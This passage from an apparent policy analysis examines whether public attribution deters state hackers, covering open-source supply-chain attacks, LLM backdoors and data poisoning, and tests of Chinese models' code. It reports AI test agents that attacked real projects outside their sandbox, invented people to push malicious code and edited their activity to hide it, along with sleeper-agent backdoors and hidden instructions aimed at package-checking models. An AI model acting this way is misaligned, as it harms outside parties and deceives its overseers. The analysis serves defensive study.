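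The researchers would also have to watch the hackers from somewhere that publication does not affect. A telecoms company such as Lumen can observe a server's traffic with many networks, so it could tell whether the hackers had stopped using the server or one customer had cleaned up its network. It would also help to track the group through unpublished traces, as Mandiant did with Unit 61398 in 2013, although Mandiant did not randomly choose which traces to withhold.

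To measure the effect of reputational damage as well, researchers could randomly assign campaigns to four treatments: publish only the technical traces, only the name of the state, both, or neither for a few weeks. If hackers reacted as strongly to the traces alone as to both, naming the state would have added little. A security company might be able to run this experiment with reports too minor to attract a minister's attention, but those reports are also the least likely to embarrass anyone.

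Governments make too few accusations for such a test. Suppose allies had chosen at random whether to name the attacker in twenty major cases, roughly the number of joint attributions between 2015 and 2025. Suppose also that three of the ten groups they named stopped hacking, and none of the ten unnamed groups did. Even that result would not be strong evidence that naming works, because if the same three groups would have stopped anyway, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all of them were among the ten named.

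Wargames can provide numbers that real cases lack. In Tantalus, a game that Booth and Reddie ran 394 times, threats of cyber retaliation were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans. A public accusation is milder than either, so it would probably deter less on its own. A new version of the game could test this by telling some players, chosen at random, that the only consequence of an attack would be public blame. The main weakness would be that players do not have to live with the reputation they earn.

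## State attacks on open-source packages used to build AI, 2024–2026

Hackers who work under invented names can abandon the reputations they earn. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. One volunteer maintained the project in his spare time. Other accounts, probably also fake, complained to him about slow progress, and he gradually gave Jia Tan more control. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could eventually have given its owner access to a large share of the world's servers.

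Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor the next month after noticing that remote logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached only a few early-release editions of Linux. Some researchers suspected a state, since few criminals would work for more than two years before earning anything, but no government has publicly blamed a state for the attack. By contrast, the American government took four months to name Russia's SVR as responsible for the SolarWinds attack.

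The attackers lost their backdoor and the work they had put into it when Freund discovered it. But the damage to reputation fell on Jia Tan, probably a made-up identity. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, a report by Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, says that such attackers treat legitimacy as "an asset to be spent once, at the moment of maximum access".

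An attacker who can abandon an identity has little to fear from public blame. A higher chance of failure would have been more likely than the threat of blame to deter the XZ attackers.

### A group that investigators could name

Investigators have had much more success with a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet and Google calls UNC1069. In 2026, three large companies, one after another, publicly linked it to attacks on open-source packages, so its behaviour is a useful test of whether exposure deters state hackers.

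On 31 March 2026 the hackers used a maintainer's account to publish two tampered versions of axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to communicate with web servers. Developers normally download axios more than 100 million times a week. For about three hours, anyone who installed either version also received a backdoor. Google's report on the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), attributed it to the North Korean group the same day.

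Eleven weeks later the group attacked Mastra, a framework for building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Microsoft (2026) describes how the hackers took over the account of a maintainer who could publish all of Mastra's packages. They had already uploaded a harmless copy of a popular date-handling package under a similar name. On 17 June they added malware to the copy, and within 20 minutes they had published new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages that automatically installed the copy. The malware ran during installation, so it could infect the computers of developers who installed Mastra but never used it.

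Microsoft noticed the attack because the hackers had uploaded the new version of the main package by hand, using an anonymous email service. An automated system had released every earlier version. On 19 June Microsoft attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence.

*Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Amazon's report, which followed on 29 July and linked the group, with medium confidence, to earlier compromises of three other packages. The first, typo-crypto, was compromised in March 2025 and had so few downloads that AWS thinks the hackers were practising. The other two, debug and chalk, were far more popular. In September 2025 the hackers tricked a trusted maintainer and published tampered versions of both. AWS cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that these versions affected roughly one in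 ten cloud environments within two hours.

On 20 August somebody published tampered versions of arrayref and two other packages for the programming language Rust. *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026), written for the Rust security team, reported that the tampered versions stayed online for between 86 and 107 minutes. The team thought the attackers had probably got into the maintainer's computer or accounts, but did not name a culprit. *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* (McCarthy and Read, 2026), published by Wiz, found that the attackers' servers overlapped substantially with those used against axios and Mastra, but did not formally attribute the attack to the same group.

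| Attack | Packages | Who pointed to North Korea | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | typo-crypto | AWS, with medium confidence | 16 months |
| September 2025 | debug and chalk | AWS, with medium confidence | 10 months |
| 31 March 2026 | axios | Larsen and colleagues | Same day |
| 17 June 2026 | More than 140 Mastra packages | Microsoft, with high confidence | 2 days |
| 20 August 2026 | arrayref and two other Rust packages | McCarthy and Read, from overlapping servers | Same day |

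### What the group did after each report

There is no sign that being named slowed the group down. The known attacks before Google's report came about six months apart. The Mastra attack came 78 days after the report. The attack on arrayref, if the same group carried it out, came 64 days after the Mastra attack and 22 days after Amazon's report.

The record does not show that the reports provoked more attacks. Investigators were looking harder for the group by 2026, and they may have missed earlier attacks. Google also warned in March that hundreds of thousands of stolen passwords and keys might be circulating after that spring's attacks on open-source software, which could have made further attacks easier. The hackers may also have been preparing to attack Mastra before anyone publicly blamed them for the axios attack. That explanation is weaker for the arrayref attack, which came almost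 five months after Google's report.

The group kept using some of what the reports had exposed. Its Windows backdoor in June identified itself to its server as the same very old version of Internet Explorer as the backdoor Google had described in March, and started up under the same false name. According to McCarthy and Read, the arrayref malware contacted its server in a distinctive way that Microsoft had publicly described in June. One victim reported traffic to a server address that Google had listed 142 days earlier as suspected North Korean infrastructure.

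That would make this server unusual, since most of the addresses in the Delft study had become inactive before publication. But the evidence from arrayref isn't conclusive, because another group could have copied the distinctive request from Microsoft's report, and hosting companies sometimes reassign addresses to new customers.

If the group was responsible, it probably reused its equipment because doing so did little to reduce its gains. Package registries usually remove a tampered version within hours, so the hackers make most of their gains before anyone has finished analysing the attack. Many developers' computers also don't check for addresses that security companies published months ago. Computers that did check could have blocked at least some of the traffic, so Google's list was a useful defence even though it didn't deter the group. The reuse also helps explain how Google and Microsoft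 named the group so quickly.

Only companies named the group in this sequence, and companies can't impose sanctions or expel diplomats. The group therefore lost some reputation and some of its tools without facing a new government penalty, and those losses seem to have had very little effect on it.

Other states may respond to exposure differently from North Korea, which appears in the 2026 record because its hackers carried on and investigators recognised them. Suppose hackers from three states had tried tampering with packages, and two of the states had stopped after a first public report. A list of the year's biggest attacks would include only the third state, and exposure would look useless. China's 2015 promise also shows that a state with a lot of trade to protect can respond to pressure, if only for a while.

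North Korean attacks on open-source code continued into the autumn. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) reported a campaign against projects on GitHub. It is not clear that the same group was involved. Researchers at the security company SafeDep found that 375 of the projects contained a program that fetched more code through transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain. A hosting company can shut down a hacker's server, but nobody can delete a blockchain transaction, so exposing this part of the operation would do the hackers less damage.

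### Stealing for a sanctioned government

North Korea meets four of the six conditions under which reputational damage should not deter a state. It is isolated, it stands to gain a lot from attacks, its hackers can easily replace exposed tools or simply keep using them, and accusations by companies carry no penalty. Other governments object to theft more than to spying, but their disapproval matters little to a country that already has poor relations with most of them.

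Money is the main reason for the attacks. International sanctions cut North Korea off from most ordinary trade, and it has increasingly turned to theft to raise revenue. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says* puts North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at more than $2 billion, the most in any year so far. That figure covers all North Korean hackers, and none of the companies' reports estimates how much the tampered packages earned. But the group was almost certainly after cryptocurrency. In the Mastra attack, its malware checked each victim's web browsers for 166 different cryptocurrency wallets.

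More sanctions are a poor threat against a country already under heavy ones. They may also encourage theft, since a government that cannot earn money by trading has more reason to steal it. Without relying on embarrassment, governments can reduce what the thieves gain, for example by making stolen cryptocurrency harder to spend, and developers can make the theft itself harder.

The group's motive also makes it a poor guide to what a spy agency would do with the same access. A thief benefits from reaching as many computers as possible in a few hours, while a spy might prefer to tamper with one obscure package that a particular AI company uses and stay hidden for years. The XZ Utils attackers behaved more like the spy.

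### What thieves find on an AI developer's computer

Mastra is the only package in the North Korean sequence that is specifically for AI. AI developers also install thousands of general-purpose packages, so they are exposed to attacks on software such as axios even when the attackers have no interest in AI.

AI developers' computers are attractive targets because of the access they provide. A developer typically has a login for rented cloud computers, a key for each company whose models the product uses, and permission to change the product's code. Large models are expensive to run, and anyone with these logins or keys can run them at the owner's expense. An attacker who can change the code could also pass malware on to the developer's customers.

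There is better evidence that criminals want AI credentials than that North Korea does. Microsoft's list of what the Mastra malware collected automatically includes cryptocurrency wallets, browsing history and details of the computer, but not keys for AI models. The hackers could still use the malware's backdoor to search a promising computer themselves, and one of the alerts Microsoft lists as relevant to the attack warns of someone looking for AI tools. Microsoft advised everyone affected to replace all passwords and keys stored on their machines.

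### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Criminals compromised another AI tool, LiteLLM, in 2026, and an unidentified attacker compromised it again that year. LiteLLM is a free program that lets software use models from many AI companies through a single connection, so it often has access to keys for all of them.

LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* says the first two malicious versions of the package appeared on PyPI on 24 March and stayed up for about 40 minutes. The company traced the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security tool. A week later, in their report on axios, Larsen and colleagues attributed the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that stole credentials and used them for extortion.

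TeamPCP used one attack to set up the next. The hackers tampered with a programming tool, stole logins from the developers who installed it, and used those logins to tamper with the tools those developers maintained. They were still attacking in May, so Google's report had not stopped them either. Investigators estimate that the group compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed over 500,000 credentials and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in clean-up costs (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

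On 26 August Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they allege to be leading members of TeamPCP. Krebs on Security had learned the younger man's identity in June and had been in contact with him since. Its *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes clues that probably helped lead investigators to the group's leader. The police could arrest the suspects because they lived in Perth, whereas American prosecutors could identify a North Korean hacker just as precisely and have no way to make an arrest.

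The arrests may end TeamPCP, but police have not ruled out arresting others, and somebody published the source code of the group's self-spreading malware in May. The arrests did not deter whoever attacked LiteLLM again eight weeks later.

This second attack became possible on 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to a system it used to run AI agents. Staff soon removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker used the key on 10 October to gain full control of the company's code on GitHub, and then stole two engineers' credentials.

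LiteLLM normally required approval for each new release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish updates faster, letting any two engineers approve a release. On 21 October the attacker requested a release with one stolen credential and approved it with the other. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. As with SolarWinds, customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

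The compromised LiteLLM release was on PyPI for less than two hours, but users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to Wiz figures cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) found that its malware stole cloud logins, developers' secrets and keys for AI companies' models. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon logins could reach. Wiz said this fitted a known crime, "LLMjacking", in which thieves run AI models on accounts that their victims pay for.

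None of this identifies the attacker, and the company still described them as unknown when it published its investigation two days later. The interest in free AI models suggests that the attacker wanted to make or save money. That would normally point to criminals rather than a state, but the North Korean group also steals for profit, so the motive is weaker evidence than usual. If nobody identifies the attacker, they will have kept whatever the stolen logins were worth without any damage to their reputation.

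### Cheaper code and cheaper identities

AI also makes these attacks easier to carry out. AWS explains that defenders used to catch many malicious packages because the documentation was thin or in broken English and the code was obviously copied. An attacker can now have an AI model write thousands of lines of clean, well-explained code around a backdoor, along with convincing documentation and a plausible change history. The attacker can also vary each copy, so security programs that look for known malware don't detect it.

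AWS does not say how many such packages it has found, and its parent company sells tools for detecting malicious packages, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. But the mechanism is easy to believe, since AI models are very good at writing ordinary-looking code.

This could weaken both of the main burdens that companies can impose on hackers by exposing them. Hackers could retool quickly if a model can rewrite a backdoor in an afternoon. Attribution would also be harder where it depends on recognising old code, as it partly did when Google identified the axios hackers from an updated version of their backdoor. Servers would still leave a trail, as they did with arrayref. Careful groups would benefit most, since hackers who don't bother to replace equipment that has been publicly identified may not bother to disguise their code either.

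AI could also reduce the work needed to create a false contributor like Jia Tan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes two years of skilled work to build up a trusted contributor, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Each success then takes 20 years of work on average. If AI agents can do nine-tenths of it, each success takes only two years of human work, and an attacker can pursue many projects at once. Maintainers might grow suspicious if many more strangers offered to help, but they would also suspect real volunteers, whom most open-source projects badly need.

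Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which gives attackers another way to spread malware. In "slopsquatting", an attacker learns of an invented name and registers a malicious package under it. The next developer who follows the same recommendation installs the malware without mistyping anything. The attack works only if the assistant gives the same wrong name to more than one person. AWS gives no figures for how often it has succeeded, but expects the problem to grow as AI agents install packages with little human supervision.

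AWS also expects attackers to target the AI models that many organisations now use to check new packages. A package can contain hidden instructions telling the model to approve it or skip a particular file. AWS also describes tricks that do not need AI. Hackers split malware across several packages that each look harmless, or publish a clean package that later fetches its harmful part from a server they control. With the second method, a package can pass inspection and every installed copy can still become dangerous later.

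### An AI agent that attacked a real project

In July 2026 an AI agent attempted an attack much like the one on XZ Utils, although nobody had told it to. It was taking part in a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise, in which agents based on seven models had tasks such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.

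In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the simulation. Nine of those runs used Claude Mythos 5, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says 43 of the runs overall used Claude Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, submitted malicious code and invented several people to press for its approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent left public messages explaining how to use accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used those accounts.

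All of this happened between 25 and 28 July, whereas Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning trust. The attempt may have failed because it was rushed, since the maintainer had no reason to believe a group of strangers. But an attacker whose fake identities cost almost nothing can fail many times before giving up, and AISI said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

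The test shows that a model can carry out the steps of such an attack, but it does not measure how often one would do so in ordinary use. AISI set up some tasks wrongly, so the agent believed it could not solve them within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. It is unclear how far the agent understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

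A state that wanted to use AI agents this way would need models without the usual filters, which it could get by training the safeguards out of an open-weight model. The maintainers it targeted would then see much the same thing as the maintainers in July, when unfamiliar accounts pushed suspicious code and an anonymity network hid some of the traffic. From that evidence, they would find it very hard to tell a hostile intelligence service from a criminal or a British government test gone wrong.

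The maintainers learned the truth in July because AISI worked with GitHub to notify the people its agents had contacted. A threat to name the attacker could not have prevented the attack, because no person had decided to launch it. Such a threat might make the people who run AI agents more careful, if they have a reputation to protect. AISI disclosed its mistakes within about a week and said it would restrict internet access in its tests and monitor them as they ran.

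## Tampering with AI models and training data, 2024–2026

Nobody can check an AI model by reading it, the way the maintainer could read an AI agent's malicious code before rejecting it in July 2026. A model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on huge amounts of text, and an altered number looks like any other.

Tampering can happen at several points before a user receives a model. In data poisoning, an outsider plants misleading text where a developer is likely to collect training data. An intruder can break into a developer's systems, or into a website that distributes models, and change the finished weights. The developer itself may also train hidden behaviour into the model, by choice or under orders. Any of these can produce a model backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or a date, is present.

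As of early December 2026, no state has been publicly confirmed to have tampered with a released AI model. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted backdoors, and from tests of Chinese models that write worse code for some customers than for others.

### Planting a backdoor

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, about language models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the year was 2024. Such behaviour survived the usual safety training, whether on examples of good answers, on human ratings, or on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour (adversarial training). According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour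 instead of removing it.

A backdoor's trigger can be as ordinary as the year given in a prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that models with such triggers pass standard safety evaluations. Testers in 2023, for example, would have missed a backdoor triggered by the year 2024 unless they had put that year in their prompts.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, so their results apply best to a dishonest developer or an intruder with similar access. An outsider who can only publish web pages has much less control. This seemed to be a bigger handicap with larger models, because earlier experiments assumed the poisoner controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would mean planting 260 million tokens.

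In October 2025, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, showed that a poisoner may need far fewer poisoned documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

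The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. This time the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples even when there was a hundred times as much clean data.

A state could easily publish 250 web pages, but the developer would have to collect them and fail to filter them out. Making a model output gibberish is also of little use to a spy. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data slowly weakened one type of backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the rest of the training that commercial models go through. They also did not test whether a more useful behaviour, such as sabotaging code for one particular customer, would take more documents. Their largest models were small by current standards,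 with about a fiftieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025.

### Finding a backdoor

Ordinary malware usually leaves evidence that investigators can trace. The North Korean group's tampered packages, for example, contacted servers that companies could recognise. But a backdoored model can run on the victim's computers without contacting any outside server. If it sabotages code, the flaws can look like ordinary mistakes made by programmers or by models that haven't been tampered with. Data poisoning may leave even less evidence, because the poisoned pages are a tiny part of the training data and their author can delete them afterwards.

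Tampering with an open-weight model carries one risk for attackers that tampering with a server doesn't. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so every copy preserves the evidence. Someone could use a detection method invented in 2030 to find a backdoor planted in 2026.

Methods for detecting backdoors are improving. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger for a model's hidden behaviour. When that behaviour was producing a fixed piece of text, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When it was writing insecure code, which is closer to what a saboteur would want, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The largest model in either test had 14 billion parameters, so the results cannot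 be used to certify a leading model as clean.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to test whether a scanner is reliable enough to support an accusation. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the thirteen. Even with a much lower error rate, most flagged models could be clean if backdoors are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a website scans 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would catch about nine backdoored models and flag about 100 clean ones.

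Other methods look for clues about a trigger instead of the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method did not find the lines, but it pointed to prompts about playing an archaic character. Such a clue could help investigators, because the subject of a trigger may show whom the attacker wanted to harm.

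Researchers can also watch a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, in models backdoored to switch from English to French or German, internal features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted these triggers and knew what they were looking for. The paper on the Microsoft scanner cites similar success in detecting that a model was about to misbehave, without knowledge of the trigger, but researchers had backdoored those models too.

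A skilled attacker might plant a backdoor that is much harder to find. Cryptographers have argued since 2022 that someone who controls the training can, in principle, hide one that no practical test would reveal. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites that work and a newer paper, *Training-based backdoors are not cryptographic*. If the claim in the newer paper's title is right, backdoors that come from ordinary training lack this theoretical protection, though they may still be hard to find in practice.

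### From a flaw to a penalty

Before an attacker can be punished for sabotage, investigators have to find the flaw, show that someone put it there on purpose, and work out who did.

The intent behind ordinary malware is rarely in doubt, but a model that writes insecure code may just be badly trained. Even if investigators prove tampering, the culprit could be the developer, one of its employees, an intruder or a stranger who edited a web page. Code and servers that hackers have used before often help investigators identify them, but a poisoned document may contain no trace of either.

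Investigators must overcome each of these difficulties in turn, so the chances of success at each step are multiplied together. The table uses invented numbers, and each chance assumes that investigators succeeded at the previous step. The possible losses, 10 for an intelligence service and 200 for a company with customers, come from the attacker's inequality at the start.

| | Ordinary malware | Model backdoor |
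|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone finds the flaw | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of then proving intent | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of then identifying the author | 50% | 30% |
| Overall chance of a penalty | 36% | 1.8% |
| Expected penalty for the intelligence service | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Expected penalty for the company | 72 | 3.6 |

As in that example, an attacker holds back only if the expected penalty is more than 8. With these numbers, the intelligence service would carry out either attack, while the company would use the model backdoor but not ordinary malware.

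If better scanners raised the chance of finding the flaw from 20% to 45%, the company's expected penalty would be 8.1, just enough to deter it. Scanners would not deter the service even if they found every backdoor, because its expected penalty would still be only 0.9.

### Who would pay

The table is too pessimistic about companies in one respect. A company's name is on its model, and customers don't need proof of intent before they switch to a competitor. Suppose the company would lose 60 from customers leaving as soon as someone finds a backdoor. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 12, which is enough to deter the company even if no one investigates further.

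Chinese developers have a large market to protect. Luria (2026) says in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Among American companies, the legal company Harvey uses Moonshot's Kimi in its new model, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A proven backdoor in one Chinese model could drive customers away from all of them.

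If an intelligence service planted a backdoor in a company's model and the backdoor was discovered, the company would lose its customers whether or not it had known. The intelligence service would bear very little of that loss. The risk of exposure therefore gives companies a good reason to guard their training data and weights, but it does little to deter attackers.

### Why a company's reputation may not protect its users

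A state could order a company to cooperate. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) notes that Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and that developers have to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Every generative AI service in the country also needs government approval. If refusing an order would cost a company 100 in business at home, an expected loss of 12 abroad would not stop it from obeying.

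But the state would have its own reasons to be careful. China benefits when foreign companies depend on its models, and its state media take some pride in their success. Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), a Korean-language article from the state news agency, reported that open-weight models had overtaken closed ones on an American platform, mainly because of Chinese models. The government might not want to risk that position for a slightly better chance of breaking into some companies. It might be more willing in a war, when it would have less trade to lose. This is speculation about motives, since there is no public evidence that China has ordered a company to plant a backdoor.

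An intruder could act without the company's knowledge. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Websites that distribute models are also vulnerable. Xinhua reported that about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 during a test by OpenAI. It did not report that the agents altered any models, but state hackers with enough access could replace a popular model's weights, and its developer would probably get the blame.

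Attackers may not need to break in, because anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the result. Luria's company, Hirundo, did this openly when it removed Chinese political alignment from a version of Qwen and put it on Hugging Face. Someone with worse intentions could publish an altered model just as easily, and the original developer's concern for its reputation would not protect the people who downloaded it.

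Penalties can also fail to deter a company that expects them regardless of how it behaves. On 20 October 2026 the American government published an order, dated 24 July, that told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) shows that the order was mainly about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities can access private companies' systems. The order said only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". China accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security.

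The law behind the order grew out of a similar 2017 ban on the Russian security company Kaspersky's products, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Such bans are a sensible precaution for agencies that handle sensitive data, which cannot wait for proof of spying. But honest conduct would not have spared DeepSeek from this ban. Suppose a company has 200 to lose, and bans based on its nationality take away 150. Only the remaining 50 depends on its conduct, so the chance of a penalty needed to deter it from sabotage rises from 4% to 16%.

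### What tests of Chinese models found

CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, published the best-known government evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common method of getting round safety rules, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

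None of this amounts to a backdoor, and CAISI did not report any hidden triggers or sabotage. It would be strange for China to deliberately build a model that anyone can hijack, because its rivals could hijack it too and Chinese users would be at risk. The political narratives are probably deliberate, but they reflect censorship that Chinese law openly requires. The announcement openly favored American technology, with the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", but that does not make the measurements wrong.

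A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results "languish[ed]" for months while the Commerce Department hesitated to publish them. If testers had found a backdoor, a similar delay would have left users exposed and reduced the attacker's expected penalty.

CrowdStrike's study, published in November 2025, is more relevant to sabotage. The company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and changed only a phrase about who or what the code was for. With no such phrase, 19% of the code had serious vulnerabilities. When CrowdStrike wrote that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly worse. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's website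 or app could not have caused the difference.

The Tibet result is less striking than it sounds. CrowdStrike sent each combination of phrases 250 times, so the rise was from about 48 vulnerable programs to 68. Two sets of 250 would differ that much by chance about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations. An AI model graded the code, and was right about 91% of the time in a small human check. But chance would not produce a pattern that follows the subjects Beijing dislikes, so the wider pattern is better evidence than any single figure.

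CrowdStrike said it could not determine the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested "emergent misalignment", which Lawfare explains as narrow training having bad effects on unrelated tasks. Training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this may have made its code for those customers worse. This idea fits an earlier report on CrowdStrike's research, in which the groups that got worse code included the Islamic State, according to OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). A Chinese saboteur would have little reason to single out the Islamic State, but a model could easily associate it with something bad.

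DeepSeek-R1's refusals look more deliberate. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in detail. Users can see this censorship, whereas a saboteur would want to hide the tampering from them.

### Worse code for American customers

Two companies have since tested whether Chinese models write worse code for the American government or its suppliers. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and one American one. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities when the customer was an American federal agency, and two other Chinese models produced 20% and 5% more. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no change, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that it had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models.

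Kimi's result is evidence against a national policy of sabotage, since its developer is subject to the same laws as the other Chinese developers. Booz Allen wrote that the models "did not generate backdoors". Its figures also need some caution, because models refused so many tasks that the company could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. Booz Allen says every Chinese model refused all the mock tasks aimed at China, but its own figures put DeepSeek's average refusal rate at 8%. The company also sells AI evaluations to the government.

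One of its examples suggests how bad code could arise without sabotage. MiniMax M2.5, another Chinese model, was asked to write air-defence software. Its written reasoning cited a rule against military work, but it produced the code anyway, with unusually many errors. Such a rule could hurt American defence contractors in particular, even if nobody intended to target them.

Hirundo's test in October 2026 relied less on judgement. The company had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times and then attacked the finished apps. Apps for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the rates as 70% and 59%. With 190 apps for each customer, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. Even the lower rate makes the model a poor choice for anybody's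 defence software.

Luria says the flaw proves that the problem is in the model's weights. That is probably true, but it doesn't show intent, because accidental biases are in the weights too. When Hirundo removed the model's political alignment, the gap between customers disappeared. This supports CrowdStrike's suggestion that bad code is a side effect of political training, because a separate backdoor could well have survived. Hirundo sells this treatment, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

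These studies neither establish deliberate sabotage nor rule it out. A clever saboteur might want what the tests found, a small increase in flaws that looks like an accident. More such tests could show that the effect is real, but proving intent would probably require evidence from inside the company, such as training records, an order from officials or an employee's testimony.

### Have the findings hurt adoption?

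Chinese models have continued to spread. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, although the low starting point exaggerates the growth. On 25 August 2026, nine months after CrowdStrike's study, open-weight models accounted for 54% of the traffic on the American platform that Xinhua described. By then, congressional committees were investigating Airbnb and other companies for using Chinese models.

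These figures do not measure how the findings affected demand. Chinese models are cheap and were improving quickly, so their use might have grown even faster without the bad publicity. Nobody seems to have compared customers who knew about the studies with similar customers who did not, or tracked one model's downloads before and after a report. The ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies is the clearest commercial penalty, but it was mainly about data and did not depend on proof of tampering.

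Testing within China puts even less pressure on developers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese research institute found serious security risks in some of the country's models. The institute published most of the results without naming the models, so customers cannot tell which of them to avoid.

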